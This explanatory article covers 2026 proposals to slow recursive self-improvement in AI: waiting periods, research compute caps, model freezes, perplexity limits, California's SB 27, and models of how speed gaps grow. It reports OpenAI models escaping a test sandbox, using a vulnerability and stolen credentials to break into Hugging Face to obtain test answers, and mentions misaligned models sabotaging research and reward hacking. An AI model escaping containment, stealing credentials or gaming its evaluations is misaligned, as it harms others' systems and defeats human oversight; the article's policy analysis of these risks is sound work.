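# Speed limits on recursive self-improvement in AI: what they would cost, and whether small differences in speed decide outcomes

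## What is recursive self-improvement, and why limit its speed?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. A speed limit on RSI is any rule that caps the speed of this loop without stopping AI development. The idea of such a loop dates from 1965, but calls for a limit began in 2026, largely from people who work on RSI themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a small limit on its own work. People disagree about what a company or country would lose by accepting a limit, and much of the disagreement is about how AI progresses.

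### How a frontier model gets built

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. To develop one, researchers first test ideas for better training methods or mixes of data on small models, and keep the ideas that improve them. Engineers then write the code that combines these ideas and prepare thousands of chips for a large training run, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit enormous amounts of data. After that, the company trains the model further to make it usable, then tests it. The experiments and the large run both use computing power, or "compute", which is expensive and scarce, so the company has to choose which experiments to run.

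In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the human part of this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, divide the work in nearly the same way and call the ability to pick worthwhile experiments "research taste".

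AI took on the engineering first. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand. Then they began copying snippets from chatbots, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes. It took about two hours to do what would normally be two or three days of work.

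Research is further behind, though by less than one might expect. Anthropic asked a group of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, shared their findings, and did far better than two human researchers had done in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

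So people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Favaro and Clark concede that today's methods may never produce that kind of judgement. They think this limitation matters less than it sounds, because great ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". But in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says that the growing share of AI-written code shows a helpful technology and not "a great leap".

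### From Good's argument to partial and full RSI

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI).

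Good's argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving, but not to expect them to improve quickly. If each round of improvement took twice as long as the one before, or yielded half as much, machines would keep improving without an intelligence explosion. Good also started from a machine already well past human ability, whereas today's systems do some of the work of improving AI very well and some of it badly.

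Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In a present-day laboratory it is mostly a company full of people using this year's model to make next year's. The speed of improvement depends on how much of the work those people still do. A bank's programmers may write software faster with Claude, but nothing they write goes into the next Claude, so this is ordinary use of an AI tool. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write training code for its successor, that work does contribute to the next model. This is partial RSI, in which AI does a share of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. Under full RSI, humans no longer take part.

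Under partial RSI, the work that people still do limits the pace of progress. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the speed of the whole. If people do a tenth of the work and AI makes the other nine tenths instantaneous, the whole process goes ten times faster, and further improvement in AI cannot speed it up more until people hand over some of their tenth. Anthropic has already met a mild case of this, when Claude was producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Full RSI would remove the human limit, and progress would then depend on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods, which AI may also provide. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's forecast that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is a technique that gets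 more capability out of the same chips.

Even people at the same company use the term differently. In June, Favaro and Clark reserved "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its successor with full autonomy, and wrote "We are not there yet". Three months later their chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that RSI was starting to happen across the industry. Some of the apparent progress comes from the change of definition, since Amodei meant the partial kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he still said at the end of November that models could not build their successors without human intervention, though they might be able to in the near future.

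Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years. An intelligence explosion now means a takeoff in which each improvement brings the next one sooner, though Good used the phrase more broadly. Fist and Khan think that scarce compute or diminishing returns to research could hold progress to its current rate even as AI takes over more of the tasks, but that a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation.

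A developer's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. If a follower will need until July to match what the leader can do in January, the lead is six months. Pacing is the policy of developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, and a speed limit on RSI is one way to do it.

### How the demand for a limit arose in 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to use it if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They did not offer to slow or pause first, and thought that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had taken a different position the day before.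 It wanted democratic governments to set the rules, and opposed leaving decisions about the pace of AI to any one lab, company or interest group (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Outsiders were suspicious of Anthropic's essay. Giansiracusa did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down", and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all boarding a "hype train". Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier. A company about to go public gains if people believe its product is about to transform the world. That is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't affect whether a slowdown would be wise.

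OpenAI disclosed in July that a pair of its models had escaped from a test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger research system that it had not released. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to Fist and Khan, many copies of the models had worked together, exchanging hundreds of thousands of messages and sharing the exploits they found. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security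 Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

The models were cheating on a test and not building anything, so none of this was RSI. It is still relevant to RSI because companies plan to give models like these more and more of the work of building their successors, and here a leading developer had lost track of what its models were doing.

On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It drew 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand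 or control the resulting systems". They wrote that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need.

They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some went further in personal comments beneath the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. This comparison adds a threshold to Good's idea, because a chain reaction feeds itself only above a critical point and dies away below it.

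In his September essay, Amodei went beyond the request for an option and called for using it. He gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents just as misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempting an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

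Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf himself objected to who was speaking, because Anthropic was winning the race at the time and he did not want its chief executive, or the industry, to decide how fast the race should go.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a stop as infeasible and undesirable. He outlined legislation based on five principles, one of them "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Meanwhile, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to work on its successors. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this barely deserved comment. He had earlier compared the race to driving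 at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50, but after reading the second essay he changed the 50 to 85.

### Why slower might be safer

It takes time to test a new model, find out why it misbehaves, and build monitoring to catch the misbehavior next time, and much of this safety work can start only once the model exists. One recent Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, was so much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws that the company at first declined to release it publicly. Fist and Khan warn that if automated research speeds up progress enough, jumps of that size might come every week or even every day. Defenders would have less time to prepare for each jump, and the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones would widen.

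Full RSI would also make it harder for people to oversee AI, because engineers would no longer learn about models by building them. Favaro and Clark worry that misalignment, which is rare in today's models, could build up from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems. They also think well-aligned models might solve safety problems that people have been unable to solve, or might be wise enough to halt. They do not claim to know which outcome is more likely, and they doubt that anyone could build the tools to find out in time.

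Whether delay helps depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, which left researchers little to study. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A 14-day wait is much shorter than that, but he has said that Anthropic may lengthen it and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

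Longer delays would allow more safety work but, unlike shorter ones, might have drawbacks. Amodei holds that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei considers the lead over China large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Yet his own colleagues had warned in June that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

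One side says that a modest limit does little harm to a leader, because a delay of a few weeks or months leaves most of its lead intact. The other side says that even a small loss of speed can decide the outcome, because if each improvement speeds up the next, a small gap grows until nobody can close it. Both sides are making assumptions about whether each round of improvement shortens the next, and for how long that can continue.

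## What would a speed limit restrict, and how much delay would it cause?

A developer needs chips, ideas and labour to build a better model, which then supplies some of the labour for building the next one. Each proposed speed limit restricts part of this process. A waiting period delays the use of the newest model in research, and a research compute cap limits how many chips researchers can use. Other proposals hold a model back once its capability passes a certain level, or until its developer shows that the risks are under control.

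Estimates of the resulting delay range from two or three days to about a year. Most come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group campaigns for a slowdown and has advised a co-sponsor of the California bill described below, so it is not neutral.

### How the AI Futures Project estimates a delay

In the group's model, an AI's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the software uses that power. Human and AI researchers run experiments to make the software more efficient, and each gain is harder to find than the last. As AI becomes more capable, it takes over more of this research.

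The group runs the model with and without a limit and compares the dates on which AI reaches two milestones, which Lifland (2026) describes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The earlier milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, so the group draws them from wide ranges and reports the median result. One important parameter, how strongly research progress depends on compute for experiments, is based on AI researchers' opinions. Lifland calls the estimated delays highly uncertain, so small differences between them, such as two months versus ten weeks, mean little.

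### Waiting periods

Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, says companies have used AI to improve AI for years, mostly in dull ways such as writing code to filter data. He proposes drawing a line somewhere between that and full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so the company can still sell the new model or use it for safety work.

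The wait comes after a model is trained and before it starts doing AI research, which is the step that makes self-improvement recursive. During the wait, people keep working with the older models and the same chips. Suppose work that takes a team three days with the old model would take two with the new one. In a 60-day wait, the team does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days rather than 60.

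According to Lifland, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. The delay is roughly one waiting period at the first milestone and nearly two at the second. It grows because using an older model slows only the AI's share of the research, and AI does all of the research after full automation. New models also arrive faster by then, so a 75-day-old model is further behind the newest. A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, which changes the shape of the growth curve.

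These figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its model slightly every week might never trigger the rule, unless the agency compared each version with one from several months earlier.

A company could get around a wait in other ways. Its staff could use the commercial version of their own new model for research, or use a competitor's model. An outside firm could do research with the new model and pass on the results. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, lists these routes and concludes that an inspector would have to account for all of a company's computing power to enforce even a rule that doesn't mention compute.

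Amodei expects pacing as a whole to gain more time than these delays would. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, quotes him as seeing a strong chance of "at least an extra year or two" if the United States and China each slow themselves down and the United States blocks theft and shipments of materials to China. By Lifland's numbers, a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide a few months of that. Lifland wants a longer wait, and in August he and his coauthors suggested nine months in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

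### A cap on research compute

Under a research compute cap, a company may use only a set share of its computing power to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under a cap of about 20%, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%, while safety research and misuse monitoring also get more. The chips stay in use, and the company can keep earning money from them.

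Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments, preparing training data, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

How would fewer chips cost that much time? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

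speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Software progress needs researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. If a cap cut research compute by three quarters and labour stayed the same, software progress would fall to 0.25^0.45, or about 54%, of its former speed. The real loss would be larger, because AI researchers and final training runs use the same chips.

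Another rough calculation gives a delay about as long as Larsen and Dean's. Suppose a company's computing power quadruples every year. A cap that removes three quarters of its research compute leaves its researchers with what they had a year earlier. They stay about a year behind while the growth continues, because a percentage cap rises with the number of chips the company owns. The company could even get back to its old level of research compute by adding enough chips for other uses.

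Slower growth in the supply of chips would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. The model assumes there is no takeoff driven by software alone. If better software can lead to still better software without more chips, limits on compute would slow progress less.

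People have proposed several versions of the cap. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested minimum shares for other uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, which would leave 5% for everything else. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard ceiling with a progressive tax below it, and also limits the size of any single training run in case a company evades the main limit.

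One objection is that a cap limits the compute that goes into research rather than the progress that results. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous writer at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on the amount of compute would not directly restrict, though it would leave researchers with fewer chips for finding further efficiency gains. Tadepalli calculates that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration and that AI accounts for less than half of it, which would favour a cap.

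In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether a company must slow its research to do more safety work. In Gan's model, the company can take chips for safety research from capabilities research or from serving customers, and taking them from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. In the baseline case, doing this early in the takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This is a serious argument against delaying capabilities to make room for safety research, but the starting probabilities are assumptions. The model also bars the regulator from delaying any capability beyond a set deadline, so the comparison has little bearing on a slowdown of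 many years.

### How an auditor could check a limit

A company under a cap has a motive to label its capabilities research as something else. On the website for their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system of audited disclosures. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with its owner, the chip type, the time, and the model, code or data involved. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into capabilities research and everything else. Then it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the result.

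The auditor has to find out whether the chips it knows about are doing what the company reports, and whether the company is using others it hasn't disclosed. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about rented computers outside the company and about capabilities research labelled as something harmless. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts, so nobody can check later what the models were doing for those customers. Work for customers can also contribute to research if the company trains its next model on the output, and the disclosure would have to show how much of the output is used this way.

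Dean and Larsen do not trust the basic version of this system against a company determined to cheat, but they think that with further safeguards an auditor could keep the error to about 6% even then. They also want companies to publish the figures where false statements have legal consequences, such as in their financial reports. An executive who has to sign the figures will want to be sure that no subordinate has made them up.

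Inspectors don't need such a system to check whether a company has switched off all its chips, but almost every milder limit depends on knowing what the chips are doing. Lifland gives the example of a rule that delays large training runs. An inspector might confirm that the known data centres are idle while the company trains its model somewhere else.

### Freezing the models that do research

A freeze bars models above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research, so the models used for research stop improving. A company may still build and sell more capable models, but it has to build them with people, chips and the permitted AI. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) contrasts a freeze with a waiting period, under which research models keep improving but always stay some months behind the newest.

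A freeze therefore breaks the feedback from one generation to the next, provided the level is low enough. If the permitted models can already do all the research, the freeze comes too late to keep people involved, although it still stops the AIs doing the research from getting better at it. The length of the delay depends on where the government sets the level and how long it stays there. The August proposal allowed the level to rise over time, and the group's best guess at how to set it was to let only models at least nine months old do research. A model's age is easier to establish than its capability. If the rule depends on a test score, a company that wants to use its new model has an incentive to test it badly.

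Freezes and waiting periods have a safety benefit that compute caps lack. Under a cap, the newest model still works on its successor, but with fewer chips. A misaligned model could use that position to sabotage the research or pass its own goals to the next model. With a freeze or a long wait, older, less capable models do the work, and researchers have months to study the new one before it works on anything important.

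A cap slows research from its first day, while a wait has most of its effect late in the takeoff. Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better, but expect they may change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two.

### Limits that depend on risk or capability

Caps and waits apply however safe a model is, and many people would find it more sensible to slow down only when there is a reason to. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues described a stricter version in which independent assessors estimate the risk and companies must keep it below a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. To stay below the maximum, a company makes a safety case, which is an argument with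 evidence that its model will not cause a catastrophe.

Such a rule would give companies a good reason to make training safer. A company might accept a safer training method even if it needs ten times as much compute, and a company with a strong safety case could go ahead. But nobody can yet measure existential risk to anywhere near the nearest percentage point. Assessors would have to make judgement calls with billions of dollars depending on them, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the power to block models. Lifland and colleagues considered this the ideal regime if done well, but Lifland now prefers compute caps to blocking models that lack a good enough safety case. The delay could range from nothing to years, depending on how soon a company can convince the assessors.

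OpenAI's proposal replaces part of this judgement with a number. A language model predicts text one fragment at a time by giving each possible next fragment a probability. Perplexity measures how uncertain these predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. They measure it right after pretraining, the large first training run.

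Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage. He published OpenAI's own loss figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

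Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They said that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

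Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but did not think that loss alone could serve as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so 0.8 at one may not mean the same as 0.8 at another. Loss also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the later o3 reached 149 with a similar loss.

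If governments limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, a perplexity limit can at most halve the speed of progress, so two years' progress would take up to about four years. Ivanov is unsure that it holds. Companies under a limit would also put far more effort than they ever have into the methods it still allows, so it may slow progress by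 less than half.

A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that might be extremely capable but has infinite perplexity because it gives the letter Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick with the training data, and it isn't always clear what counts as a trick. For example, a company could have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several fragments at once, which would also make its perplexity hard to compare. The models that companies have already pretrained may also need only further training to fully automate AI research. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would establish that companies accept limits, and others could improve the standard later.

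### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap with a waiting period. Its sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

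*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two limits, which would start on 1 April 2027. They would apply to "very large frontier developers", companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months. The first limit would cap the percentage of its compute that a company could use for frontier research. The second would apply for a certain period after a company last changed a frontier model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). During that period, the company could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security, but it could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to improve its training methods in any important way.

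Becker has left both the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can work out the delay yet. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might cause a delay of "quite optimistically, a year or so".

Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their use of compute and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum share of compute for safety or limit the rate of progress in other ways. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these powers extend to speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He expects good objections to its main provisions. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon already has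 doubts about limiting a percentage of compute.

The largest loophole is the exemption for smaller models. Neither limit covers models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and training methods improve so fast that a new model just under the threshold may outperform a much larger one from several months earlier. A company could then obey the waiting period and still do its research with a new small model that is better than any larger model the waiting period allows. Lifland and colleagues want to revise or remove the exemption.

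A company could also let a startup do research with its newest model and then obtain the results. It may choose its own method for counting operations, and if it uses several kinds of chip, it can pick the count that makes its research look smallest. Independent verification of the reports begins only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect, and until then the state has no power to audit. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or, if greater, a percentage of worldwide revenue that is also left blank.

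White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January. That leaves less than three months to pass a law that takes effect on 1 April. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research, and his colleagues give later months of the same year. Even a fast legislature may be too slow if these estimates are right, but there will be time to correct the bill's mistakes if full automation comes a few years later.

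A stricter state law or a federal law could supersede it. SB 11, a separate California bill, would impose what KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* appeared.

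### Why the delays differ so much

Anthropic has already postponed its next pretraining run from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Lifland's group estimates that this delay of at least six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, the smallest of the estimates, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

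Postponing a training run delays only one step, and only once. Anthropic's researchers kept their chips and their best models, and went on looking for better methods. The run can use everything they found in the meantime when it starts in January, so the new model should be better than the November one would have been. The company loses six weeks of the new model's help with research, minus whatever it gains from the extra preparation.

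A waiting period takes away the same help after every new model, so repeated 14-day waits cause more delay than a single six-week one. A compute cap restricts more, because it takes chips away from experiments, AI researchers and training all at once. It also applies every day, including today, when people still do much of the research and a waiting period makes little difference. The cap behind the one-year estimate is also strict. A milder cap of 15% would barely affect a company that normally spent 20% of its compute on research.

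Häggström calculates a longer delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait, using much simpler arithmetic. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of RSI and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, compared with the AI Futures Project's four. Häggström assumes that nothing happens during each wait and that nothing accumulates for later use. He makes these assumptions to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, and still finds the resulting delay pitiful.

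His calculation leaves out the work researchers do during each wait. If they work two thirds as fast with the old model as they would with the new one, as in the example above, each wait delays them by less than five days, and six waits delay them by 28 days, or four weeks. This matches the other estimate partly by luck, since the two have different end points and the six generations are a guess. Häggström suspects that six is too many. If companies released twenty small upgrades and had to wait after each, his method would give 280 days, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as a generation.

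### What piles up under a limit

A limit can also lose some of its effect after it ends. Work that a company could not use during the limit may still be available afterwards, allowing it to improve its models unusually quickly. This is called an overhang, and AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how much the top developers could improve their models in a short time if they were allowed to and wanted to.

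Each kind of limit leaves a company with different resources it could use later. If it may continue research but not pretrain a better model, it accumulates methods it hasn't used yet. Under a compute cap, it has plenty of chips serving customers, which it could move back to research overnight. Under a waiting period or a freeze, it has finished models that are better than those its researchers may use and that it can put to work as soon as the rule lapses.

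AI Impacts describes two extreme cases for a lab that pauses for six months. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab jumps back to where it would have been once it restarts, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate from where it stopped and stays six months behind permanently. The actual effect lies somewhere between, and AI Impacts does not claim to know where. A complete catch-up is unlikely because engineers learn from each training run how to do the next larger one, and because a more capable model would have brought in money, staff and help with research during the pause. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic, in which a six-week delay shrinks to two or three days, is close to the catch-up case.

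This is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers to slow research itself and not only training. Unused methods are dangerous to keep because a spy or a departing employee can take them, in a few pages of notes, to a company or country that has no limit. Chips that have been moved are hard to steal, but they are easy to move back.

Overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A court might strike down the law, or a rival's breakthrough might frighten the government into repealing it. If the government instead raises the ceiling gradually, the company uses up its overhang a little at a time. Larsen and colleagues argue that even a sudden end does net harm only if the burst of progress afterwards does more harm than the time gained beforehand did good. That is a real possibility, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, and a burst would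 shorten the period in which they have them.

Overhang helps a company that is worried about its competitors, because the faster the company catches up after a pause to where it would have been without one, the less of its lead it loses.

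## When does a small difference in speed become a large gap?

The AI Futures Project and Häggström both measure the drawback of a speed limit as time lost. A three-month delay might leave a developer with nine tenths of its rival's capability or a thousandth of it, depending on how strongly AI's current capability affects the speed of further progress.

### One equation with three cases

Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability. Mathematicians write the speed at which A rises as dA/dt. In the simplest models of self-improvement, this speed depends only on A itself:

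dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and p sets how strongly capability affects the speed of progress. If p = 0, capability doesn't affect speed, and A rises by the same amount every month. If p = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth, like compound interest. If p = 2, doubling capability makes progress four times as fast.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so a more capable developer grows by a smaller percentage than a less capable one. When p is 1, both grow by the same percentage. When p is above 1, the more capable developer grows by a larger percentage, so its percentage lead increases.

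The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how p follows from a standard economic model of research. In that model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. A number λ, at most 1, measures how much the extra researchers add. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, and a number β measures how quickly. Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A is the efficiency with which they use the chips. Doubling A then doubles the amount of AI labour, and

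p = 1 + λ − β.

Progress therefore accelerates if extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. For example, p is 1.2 when λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. People disagree about the real values.

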